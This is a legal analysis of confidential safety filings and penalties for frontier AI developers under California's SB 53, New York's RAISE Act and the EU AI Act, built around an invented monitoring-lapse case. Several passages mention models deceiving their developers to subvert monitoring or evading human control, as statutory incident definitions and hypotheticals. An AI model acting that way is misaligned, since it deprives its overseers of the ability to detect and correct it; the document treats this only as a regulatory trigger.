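# Enforcement powers and penalties behind confidential frontier AI safety reports in California, New York and the EU

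## What safety information do developers file in confidence, and who receives it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic build. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have each passed laws that require the developers of these models to publish some documents about how they handle the risk of a catastrophe, and to send or show others to a government office in confidence. In California that office is the Office of Emergency Services (OES). In New York it is a new office within the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office), and in the EU it is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

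The office that receives a filing cannot always penalize the developer. In California and New York, the Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, must go to court to seek the main penalties. In the EU, the Commission both receives the filings and can penalize developers.

### Who has to file

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). It has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other modifications. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that,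 together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses internally.

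New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It entirely replaced the earlier text and adopted California's two thresholds and most of its definitions, so descriptions of the RAISE Act from before spring 2026 are unreliable on what developers must file. The law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, wherever the company has its headquarters, and exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities.

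Large frontier developers must also register with the DFS office, whose public name is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). To register, a company files a disclosure statement listing its names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The statement contains no safety information, and the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed one.

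The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two states. It classifies such models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, explains that the rules apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

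### What counts as a critical safety incident

Much of the reporting in the two states depends on one definition, and the final RAISE Act repeats California's almost word for word. A critical safety incident is any one of these four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them without authority, in a way "that results in death or bodily injury";
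- there is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

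The theft of a model's weights would not meet the first definition unless someone was hurt. Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet caused harm, and it concerns the model's behavior. A company whose employees switch off a safeguard, or forget to switch it on, therefore has no critical safety incident to report unless harm follows. If the company tells the state about such a lapse at all, it will probably do so through something other than an incident report.

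### The filings, their recipients and their deadlines

| Place | Filing | Who files it | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident report | Any frontier developer | OES | 15 days after discovery |
| California | Notice of imminent risk of death or serious injury | Any frontier developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
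| California | Internal-use summary | Large frontier developer | OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| California | Employee report | Staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company | None |
| New York | Critical safety incident report | Any frontier developer | DFS office | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
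| New York | Notice of imminent risk of death or serious injury | Any frontier developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| New York | Internal-use summary | Large frontier developer | DFS office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
| EU | Technical documentation | Provider of a general-purpose model | AI Office | On request |
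| EU | Serious-incident report | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU | Model Report | Provider that has signed the Code of Practice | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market |

The incident report may be short. Both states' forms must cover the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend a report if they learn more. In New York, the 24-hour notice to the police or another safety agency does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae, which cited the DFS office's page.

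Developers file internal-use summaries at regular intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Companies often run their newest models internally for months before anyone outside can use them, and they need not publish a report until they deploy them to others. The summary is therefore a state's main source of information about that period. Both statutes require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither lists what the summary must contain, so developers have a good deal of choice about how much to write. The wording also leaves unclear what a company must file if it made no assessment, though such a company may well have broken its own framework.

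New York is a little stricter about timing. A Californian developer can set its own reasonable schedule by informing OES in writing, but in New York the DFS office must agree to any departure from the three-month rule. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the DFS office has issued guidance that summaries are due within 30 days after each calendar quarter ends.

Only California treats employee reports as a special category. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the disclosure.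 A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for the same kind of concern and generally share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the final law's ten sections, none of which concerns employees. Of the Californian filings, New York therefore requires only the incident report, the 24-hour notice and the internal-use summary. Anyone, including an employee, may report a suspected critical safety incident to the DFS office as a member of the public, but that route is of little use to an employee who knows the developer has broken a promise without harming anyone. The DFS office may also make rules that add reporting duties, for example about what a developer learns after an incident.

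In the EU, providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation on how they built and tested the model, but they hand it over only when the Commission asks. The AI Office may therefore never have seen the file of a company it has had no reason to question. Providers must report serious incidents without being asked. The Model Report comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Providers that signed the Code's safety chapter promised to send the AI Office a report on each model's systemic risks and the measures they have taken against them. This is probably the most informative of the confidential documents in the table, but providers that have not signed the chapter have not promised to write one.

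### Who else may see a filing

An office that receives a filing may sometimes pass it on. In California, OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. That provision does not mention internal-use summaries, so SB 53 neither expressly allows nor expressly forbids OES to give a summary to the Attorney General, the one official who can sue over it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows the DFS office to share both incident reports and summaries with other government bodies, and requires it to consider sending them to the state's Attorney General.

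California might eventually stop receiving some incident reports, because OES can designate a federal reporting scheme as an adequate substitute for the state's own. A developer that follows the designated scheme counts as complying with the state's reporting rules, even if the scheme does not involve reporting to California. New York allows the same substitution for incident reports but requires developers to send the state a copy.

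From 1 January 2027, OES must produce a yearly public summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and aggregated, and California's Attorney General must do the same for employee reports. New York's equivalent starts a year later. Because only a handful of companies are above the thresholds, and there are presumably few incidents, these summaries may have to be vague to preserve anonymity.

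### Three meanings of "confidential"

People call all of this information confidential, but the word covers three separate legal arrangements, which protect different documents against different people.

SB 53 allows a developer to redact the framework and new-model reports it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer itself decides what meets that test. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The redaction rule does not require the developer to send a full copy to OES or the Attorney General, so a regulator who doubts a redaction has to use some other power to obtain the text. The final text of the RAISE Act, in the bill published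 by the New York State Senate, contains the same rule, although the DFS office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

California's Public Records Act and its New York counterpart let anyone request copies of a state agency's files. Both states' AI laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from such requests, and California's also exempts employee reports. The state constitution required California's legislators to justify this restriction. They said the filings might contain information that could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident.

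The exemptions are imprecisely drafted. In both states, they cover incident reports submitted to the receiving office. Read literally, that leaves out a 24-hour notice sent to a police department, though other exemptions may well protect it. New York's clause also refers to summaries filed under section 1421 of its law, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. This looks like a mistake made in adapting the Californian text, where the summary duty is in the earlier section, and a court would probably read it as one. Still, someone requesting the summaries could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

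A duty of secrecy goes further than an exemption that lets an agency refuse a request, because it forbids staff to disclose the information on their own initiative. Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes a general duty of this kind, requiring the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in doing so. The rules in California and New York are narrower. California's OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know, and New York's DFS office must take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict them to authorised staff. The state rules do not extend these safeguards to incident reports.

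### An invented case

To compare the three systems, suppose that a large frontier developer has promised in its published framework to continuously monitor a powerful model that its staff in California and New York use for research. The developer also sells the model in the EU, where it has signed the Code of Practice and described the same monitoring in its Model Report. For six weeks, from 1 February to 14 March 2027, the monitoring is off. Nobody is harmed, and the model does not deceive anyone. After the end of March, the developer assesses the risk from internal use, as its framework requires, and so owes a summary to OES and to the DFS office. The example has four versions from this point.

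(a) The admitted lapse: the developer writes in its summary that monitoring was off for six weeks.

(b) The false filing: the developer knows about the gap and writes that monitoring was on throughout.

(c) The missing filing: the developer sends nothing.

(d) In the grave-risk version, the developer ran its monitoring as promised and followed its framework in every respect, but its summary discloses a finding that the model could evade human control and cause deaths on a catastrophic scale.

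The developer gives the AI Office the same account as the two states in every version except (c), where it gives none of them an account. No critical safety incident has occurred in any version, so neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour deadline applies, and the regulators have to rely on the routine filing. People outside the company can read the framework, which promises continuous monitoring, but they cannot check whether the company kept that promise. The regulators are in much the same position in (b) and (c), unless an employee tells them.

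## What can California's Attorney General penalise under SB 53?

California's Attorney General can ask a court to fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The power comes from one sentence in the state's Business and Professions Code, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces. It covers a developer that does any of the following:

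- fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document" that the Act requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement that section 22757.12(e) prohibits;
- fails to report an incident as section 22757.13 requires;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The penalty depends on "the severity of the violation", but the Act sets no minimum and gives no guidance on measuring severity. An earlier draft had a graduated scale and a $10 million maximum. Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty, so OES, district attorneys and injured members of the public cannot. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) shows no amendment since the Act passed.

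In every case the Attorney General must first prove that the defendant is a large frontier developer. This may be difficult, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they used to train a model. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, listed only two companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Only OpenAI had also passed the revenue threshold. This count is probably out of date.

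The penalty in section 22757.15 does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they too must report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company with $400 million in revenue hid a fatal loss of control over its model, it would break the law, but the Attorney General would need another statute to punish it.

### Missing and inadequate documents

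The internal-use summary for OES is the only document that a large developer must "transmit" rather than publish. To win a case over a missing summary, the Attorney General would have to show that the developer assessed catastrophic risk from internal use, that a summary was due and that OES did not receive one. The developer's state of mind is irrelevant to liability, so failing to file is a violation whether the developer forgot or was hiding something.

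OES's own records could prove much of this. They would show when earlier summaries arrived and should include any written notice in which the developer chose a schedule other than every three months. They would not show that the developer had made a new assessment. For evidence of that, the Attorney General might turn to an employee, or to the published framework if it commits the developer to assessments at set times.

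The Attorney General can also act over a document that does not meet the Act's requirements, because the document must be "compliant". A framework has to cover ten listed subjects, so a court can check whether any are missing. The summary has no required contents, and a single paragraph might be enough. But a summary that reports the opposite of what the assessment found is hard to call a summary of that assessment, so the Attorney General could argue that the developer has failed to transmit the required document. This argument would be useful if a court decided that the false-statement rule did not cover filings to OES.

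The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, according to a September 2025 Assembly committee analysis in the legislative record from CalMatters. The Legislature passed the bill without a correction period. A judge could still treat a trivial error as a low-severity violation and impose a small fine.

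### False statements

Section 22757.12(e) bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks.

The Attorney General would have to prove what the developer stated, that the statement was false or misleading, and that the error was material. The Act does not define "material", but in other areas of law the word usually means important enough to affect a reasonable reader's judgment. The ban on misleading statements covers some half-truths. For example, a summary that describes a monitoring system in detail without mentioning that it was off for six weeks could mislead OES even if every sentence is true. If the developer files nothing, it has made no statement,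 so the Attorney General would have to sue over the missing document instead.

A confidential summary might contain a false statement, or it could show that the developer lied elsewhere. Suppose a company tells OES in April that a model can probably evade its monitoring, then publishes a report in May that describes the risk as negligible. The confidential filing would be strong evidence that the public report was false.

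#### Does the ban cover statements made only to OES?

The ban doesn't specify an audience, which favours the Attorney General. In the full text from AGORA, the next rule, on redactions, applies "when a frontier developer publishes documents", so the drafters evidently knew how to limit a rule to publications. The Legislature also declared that mandatory reporting should give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, and told courts to interpret the Act liberally.

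A developer could reply that SB 53 is mainly about what companies tell the public, and some descriptions of the bill support this reading. The September committee analysis mentioned falsehoods in "framework or transparency reports", both of which are public. LawAI describes the ban in one passage as applying to "publishing" false statements, although that passage also mentions statements about incident reporting, and those reports go to OES.

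The history of the bill makes the developer's reading less plausible. The July 2025 draft, as described in an earlier committee analysis from CalMatters, contained the false-statement ban and required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, so the ban would have covered a false assessment. In September, legislators replaced publication with a confidential summary for OES. They amended the ban at the same time but did not limit it to public statements. It seems unlikely that they meant to let developers lie in these documents by making them confidential. A court would probably apply the ban to filings that only OES sees, though the Act does not expressly settle the point.

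#### The good-faith exception

A false statement is lawful if the developer made it "in good faith" and it "was reasonable under the circumstances". This exception covers neither honest but careless statements nor deliberate lies, however plausible. Legislators added it in September 2025.

Suppose a compliance officer tells OES that monitoring ran all quarter because an internal dashboard showed that it had. The exception probably protects the statement if the dashboard had always been reliable, but probably not if engineers had spent a month warning her that it was wrong. The case is harder if the engineers knew about the gap in monitoring but the officer had no reason to suspect it. The result would depend on whose knowledge counts as the company's, and the Act has no rule on that.

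SB 53 does not specify who must prove good faith, although its provisions on retaliation against employees set out in detail when the burden of proof moves to the developer. Courts generally expect a party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies, so the developer would probably have to prove good faith.

The exception protects only statements. A developer that honestly and reasonably believed it was following its framework, but was wrong, can use the exception to defend what it said about its compliance, but not to excuse breaking the framework.

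### Unreported incidents

To penalise a developer for an unreported incident, the Attorney General has to prove that a critical safety incident took place and that the developer discovered it but missed the 15-day or 24-hour reporting deadline.

The narrow definition of an incident is the main obstacle to penalising late reports. In September 2025 legislators limited some categories of incident to events that cause harm. The Act also excludes some dangers from "catastrophic risk", including risks from information that people could easily find without an AI model and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A developer can contest each of these points before the court considers whether a report was late.

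A late report to OES is useful evidence but may not prove the violation on its own, because the form must include the date of the incident, while the deadline runs from the date of discovery. A company that reports in June that a model deceived its overseers in January might claim it discovered this only the previous week. If its internal-use summary for March mentions the deception, that would show the company had discovered it by then.

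Members of the public can also report incidents to OES. If they reported one that the developer had not, investigators would have a reason to ask questions. OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Broken frameworks

SB 53 lets developers decide how to manage catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General must prove what the company's own framework required at the time and what the company did instead. A promise of continuous monitoring is easy to check against the company's logs, but a company would find it almost impossible to break a promise to "consider appropriate oversight".

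A developer might argue that it had already changed the promise but not yet published the change. It has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, so the version on its website can be out of date for up to 30 days. In the invented case, this argument could not excuse the whole lapse, because a change made on 1 February would have had to be published by 3 March, eleven days before the gap in monitoring ended.

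An internal-use summary is more likely than an incident report to contain an admission that the company broke its framework. The Attorney General could also learn of a breach from an employee's report. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, which could have uncovered breaches that a company did not admit. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the final vote, according to CalMatters' September analysis.

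### How many violations is a six-week lapse?

The $1 million cap applies to each violation, but the Act does not define "violation". The penalty clause refers to failing to transmit "a compliant document", making "a statement" and failing to report "an incident", so the natural reading is one violation for each document, statement or incident. But a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" might do so for an hour or a year, and the clause does not indicate how to count violations over that time.

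The table shows the highest possible penalties under three ways of counting, for the invented six-week lapse and for a developer that misses three quarterly summaries in a row. It assumes the summaries were due on the last days of March, June and September 2027, and that the Attorney General sues on 31 December.

| Way of counting | Six weeks without monitoring | Three missed summaries |
|---|---|---|
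| One continuing failure | 1 violation: $1 million | 1 violation: $1 million |
| Each broken promise or missing document | 1 violation: $1 million | 3 violations: $3 million |
| Each day | 42 violations: $42 million | 551 violations: $551 million |

California's courts have faced the same problem under older consumer-protection laws, which allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, usually called *Jayhill*, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person the sellers had misled, even if they had made several false statements to that person. If a court applied that approach to a false summary, the developer would have committed one violation however many false statements the summary contained, because OES was the only recipient.

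*Jayhill* is less helpful for a lapse in monitoring, because there is no audience to count. Later courts have counted violations by whatever unit seems reasonable in the circumstances. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), about misleading price comparisons on a shopping website, an appeal court upheld penalties that the trial judge had calculated by the day. The Attorney General could cite that case to ask for 42 violations.

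The developer would have good arguments against counting each day as a separate violation. California's legislators wrote "for each day" into other penalty laws, including laws on hazardous waste, but left it out of SB 53. The older consumer laws also cap penalties so low that the fine for a single violation would be negligible, whereas SB 53's cap is 400 times higher. Most importantly, SB 53 already ties the amount to severity, so a judge can fine a developer more for a six-week lapse than for a six-hour one without counting days. Increasing the fine for a longer lapse and also multiplying it by the number of days would punish the company twice for the same delay.

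The most likely result is therefore one violation for the lapse and three for the missing summaries. The Attorney General could still credibly threaten to use the daily count in settlement talks, since a company can't be sure a court would reject it.

### Fines, but no power to stop a model

The official summary of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describes a civil penalty for breaches of the Act's transparency rules and no other remedy. SB 53 does not authorise the Attorney General to seek an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It also does not provide for a recall or for a halt to a model's training, internal use or release.

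The Act's employment provisions do allow injunctions. An employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents and suffers retaliation for reporting a concern can ask a court for one. The court must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up, and the order stays in force while the developer appeals. An injunction can protect the whistleblower's job, but it cannot require the developer to fix the reported danger.

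California's legislators had considered much stronger powers. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required developers to be able to shut their models down, and let the Attorney General seek injunctions and damages. CalMatters' September analysis called SB 53's enforcement "much more lenient". In July 2025 a committee had proposed only that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency, but the final law omits that requirement too.

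SB 53 leaves the Attorney General's powers under other laws intact. He invoked one of these laws, the Unfair Competition Law, against OpenAI in November 2026, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, or where federal law overrides it. A company that builds models for the military might argue that its contract forbids it to describe them to OES. A court would have to decide whether the contract really conflicted with the Act before penalising the company for not submitting a summary.

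### How a filing reaches the Attorney General

The Act does not require Cal OES to refer any filing to the Attorney General, even one that admits a violation. Cal OES's web page for the developer filing portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no procedure for making referrals.

Incident reports have a clearer route to the Attorney General, because OES may send them to "appropriate state agencies" and the Attorney General's Department of Justice should count as one. The clause is oddly worded because it also lets the Attorney General transmit incident reports, as though that office would already have them. This is because the July 2025 draft would have had developers report incidents directly to the Attorney General. Legislators later made OES the recipient but did not write a clear rule for passing the reports to the Attorney General.

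It is less clear whether OES may share internal-use summaries with the Attorney General. A developer could argue that legislators deliberately left them out of the clause on transmitting reports, and that only staff with a need to know may see them. The Attorney General could reply that a lawyer investigating a violation has such a need, and that the Act does not require those staff to work for OES. The penalty clause supports this reply, because only the Attorney General can sue over a missing or inadequate summary, and it would make little sense to stop OES from revealing whether one had arrived.

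A more basic weakness is that the Act requires OES to review developers' incident reports but not their summaries. A company could admit in a summary that it had broken its framework, and OES might never read it. Even if someone at OES read the summary carefully, they would have to compare it with the published framework to recognise the violation.

If OES does not pass a filing on, the Attorney General must get it another way. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General demand unredacted copies of developers' safety records, but SB 53 has no equivalent. The Attorney General would have to use the general power to issue subpoenas in state investigations, or sue first and obtain the documents during the case. Both options depend on already having some reason for suspicion.

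Limited funding may also constrain enforcement. The Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to review incident reports, investigate and enforce the Act. It said it could not absorb the cost without new funding, according to a Senate analysis from CalMatters. The estimate seems to date from when incident reports were to go to the department, so it may now need less.

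Employees can bypass OES. LawAI points out that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of SB 53 to a government agency. The Act's own protection for staff who work on critical safety incidents matters most when a danger involves no violation. An engineer in another department who reported such a danger might have no protection. Neither protection covers contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, but the employee can also sue for damages.

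### The invented case in California

In version (a), the admitted lapse, the developer has broken its framework, and its summary proves this if it reaches the Attorney General. The developer most likely faces one penalty of up to $1 million, because it filed the required document truthfully and so committed no further violation. A judge may treat the lapse as less severe because the developer admitted it, but the Act does not promise a lower penalty.

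In version (b), the developer broke its framework and lied about complying with it. It knew that monitoring was off, so the good-faith exception does not apply. If the false-statement rule covers filings to OES, the maximum penalty is $2 million. The Attorney General might add a third violation by arguing that a false summary is not a "compliant document", but a court could well refuse to penalise the same summary twice. Proof is the greater difficulty, because the false summary gives OES no reason to suspect anything. The case would probably depend on evidence from an employee or the company's internal logs.

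The missing summary in version (c) is a violation in addition to the broken framework, and the maximum is again $2 million. OES can see that the summary it expected in the spring has not arrived, a clue it lacks in (b). The Attorney General would have to show that the developer had carried out an assessment, which it had in the invented case. But the missing summary does not reveal that monitoring was off, so an investigator who looked no further might recover a penalty for the summary and never discover the lapse.

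In version (d), the developer has followed its framework, honestly reported that its model could evade human control, and had no critical safety incident to report. It has committed none of the failures in section 22757.15, so the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty under SB 53. LawAI similarly concludes that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation.

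Continuing to use a model with this ability would, however, be a violation if the developer's own framework required it to stop. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It does not require the company to set a level of risk at which it will stop. A developer that has not promised to stop can therefore report the danger to OES, keep using the model and still comply fully with the Act.

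## How do New York's enforcement powers differ from California's?

New York's Attorney General can sue over the same four failures as California's: missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for each later one. New York's DFS office can also make rules about reporting, charge developers for the cost of supervising them and fine those that fail to register, all powers that California's OES lacks.

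### When is a violation "subsequent"?

Section 1427 of New York's General Business Law sets the penalty caps (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026). It distinguishes "a first violation" from a "subsequent violation" but defines neither.

If a developer misses three quarterly summaries before the Attorney General first sues it, the maximum penalty depends on the meaning of "subsequent". If the word means later, the maximum is $1 million for the first missing summary and $3 million for each of the other two, or $7 million in total. If a court must first have found a violation, the maximum is $1 million for each summary, or $3 million in total.

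The wording of Section 1427 favours the Attorney General. It does not mention an earlier judgment, and if one were required, a second violation committed before any judgment would be neither "first" nor "subsequent".

Other New York penalty laws give her some support. One article of the General Business Law, published by the New York State Senate, lets a court impose $100 for a first violation and $200 for "each violation thereafter", up to a total of $1,000. The limit on the total suggests that a court can count first and later violations in the same case. *Section 490-G Enforcement*, a law on recalled and unsafe products also published by the Senate, raises the maximum penalty from $5,000 to $50,000 "upon the occasion of a second violation". That phrase also seems to refer to the violation itself, not to an earlier ruling.

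Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 460-I* is a better example for developers. It triples the maximum fine, from $1,000 to $3,000, for a "second or subsequent offense". But unlike Section 1427, which is civil, it is a criminal law that imposes fines "upon conviction", so it is natural to read the higher maximum as requiring an earlier conviction.

A developer would reply that the higher cap exists to punish companies that have ignored a warning. Under the Attorney General's reading, a company that misunderstood what a summary must contain could file four inadequate ones in a year and face a penalty of up to $10 million before anyone pointed out the mistake. A judge could address this unfairness by imposing much less than the maximum, since the penalty depends on severity, so the Attorney General's reading is more likely to prevail, though a court could well disagree.

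Settlements could also cause disputes over which violation counts as a developer's first. Companies often settle without admitting that they broke the law, and a developer that did so could later argue that the settled case does not count. The Attorney General could avoid this by insisting on an admission.

The table compares the maximum penalties, counting one violation for each lapse or document.

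| Conduct | California | New York, if "subsequent" means later in time | New York, if a court must first find a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks without monitoring | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Six weeks without monitoring, then a false or missing summary | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Three missing summaries | $3 million | $7 million | $3 million |

If each day counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty in New York for the six-week lapse would rise to $124 million. The argument for counting this way is weaker than in California, because New York's legislators left a daily penalty out of section 1427 but included one in the next section, for failing to register.

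### Late incident reports

New York's Attorney General should find it easier to prove that an incident report was late, because the 72-hour deadline can start before the developer has concluded that an incident occurred.

Suppose engineers learn from logs in January that a model deceived them to get around its monitoring, but the company does not classify the event as a critical safety incident until June. In California, the company might claim that it discovered the incident in June. In New York, the Attorney General would only have to prove that the company knew enough in January to have reason to believe an incident had occurred. She would still have to show that the event met the same narrow definition of an incident.

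### What can the DFS office do itself?

DFS has broad rulemaking power in New York, but it cannot impose the $1 million and $3 million penalties. Under section 1427, the Attorney General must bring a civil action to recover them. The law firm Davis Polk says the DFS office enforces some provisions and the Attorney General enforces others. This is more accurate than the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which credits DFS with "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority".

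#### Registration and charges

The office's own fines concern registration, which SB 53 does not require. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) confirms the penalty of $1,000 a day that law firms have reported. The office can impose it, after notice and a hearing, when a company fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. A company that did not register for a year would owe $365,000, a small sum for a business with revenue above $500 million. The office cannot use this penalty against a developer that files a false internal-use summary or fails to file one.

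A missing disclosure statement might also expose the company to a lawsuit. Section 1427 covers any document that the Act requires a developer to "transmit", and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* interprets this as including the disclosure statement. The Attorney General could then seek up to $1 million on top of the daily fines. A developer could object that the Act requires it to "file" the statement, not "transmit" it, but a court would probably see little difference.

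Section 1428 bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licensing system, but the section does not allow the office to refuse or cancel a registration because a model is dangerous. A developer complies by filing the required information and paying its share of the office's costs.

Those payments should give the office steadier funding than its Californian counterparts have. The department can divide the full cost of administering the Act among the large developers, and if a developer does not pay, the office can levy an amount equal to what that developer owes. The Act does not specifically mention the cost of the Attorney General's lawsuits.

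#### Information, rules and referrals

The RAISE Act does not give the office power to issue subpoenas, inspect a developer's premises or demand its logs. Each large developer must name a contact person to receive the office's inquiries, but the Act does not expressly require that person to answer them. DFS has investigative powers under banking and insurance law, but a developer would probably dispute that these extend to AI safety.

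The New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the office to add reporting duties through rules, which could get it more information. For example, a rule could specify what an internal-use summary must contain. A one-paragraph summary that omitted a required subject would then no longer be a "compliant document", which would help the Attorney General. SB 53 gives OES no general power to add reporting duties through rules.

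The rulemaking power probably does not allow restrictions on a model, because rules must implement the Act and the Act does not limit how dangerous a model may be.

New York also has a clearer procedure than California for referring cases. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* (Public.Law) requires the DFS office to consider sending both incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Attorney General. But the office can decide not to refer them and, like OES, it does not have to review the summaries.

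### Can New York's Attorney General obtain a court order?

Section 1427 provides for penalties but, unlike some other New York laws, does not mention injunctions. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1547* (Public.Law), for example, lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop violations of a different article and make the offender give up its profits. A developer could argue that legislators deliberately left such a power out of the RAISE Act.

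The Act does not provide for injunctions, but the Attorney General could argue that she does not need it to. Section 1424, in the bill published by the New York State Senate, preserves "rights or remedies under existing law", and two existing laws could allow her to seek an injunction.

#### Executive Law section 63(12)

Section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality by a business. It also lets her issue subpoenas, a power the RAISE Act does not give her. Courts have treated violations of other statutes as illegality under this section, so repeated RAISE Act violations should qualify.

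Section 63(12) is a general law and does not depend on other statutes mentioning it, so a developer's objection that the RAISE Act doesn't mention it would probably be weak. The developer might point by contrast to another article of the General Business Law, which expressly treats repeated violations as "persistent fraud or illegality" under section 63(12).

The section can also apply to documents the public does not see. Attorney General Letitia James used it in 2022 when she sued Donald Trump and his company over financial statements given to banks and insurers.

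A court could order a developer to file overdue summaries, correct false ones or restore the monitoring it had promised. If the developer kept running a model without that monitoring, the court might ban its use until the monitoring worked. A single summary filed late, but before the Attorney General sued, might not count as repeated or persistent illegality.

#### The consumer-protection statute

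New York's consumer-protection statute also allows injunctions. It originally covered deceptive business practices, and the FAIR Business Practices Act added unfair and abusive ones, which only the Attorney General can sue over. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the Act also removed a requirement that the conduct she acts against be "consumer-oriented" or affect the public at large. That requirement would have been a serious obstacle in a case about a summary that only DFS had read.

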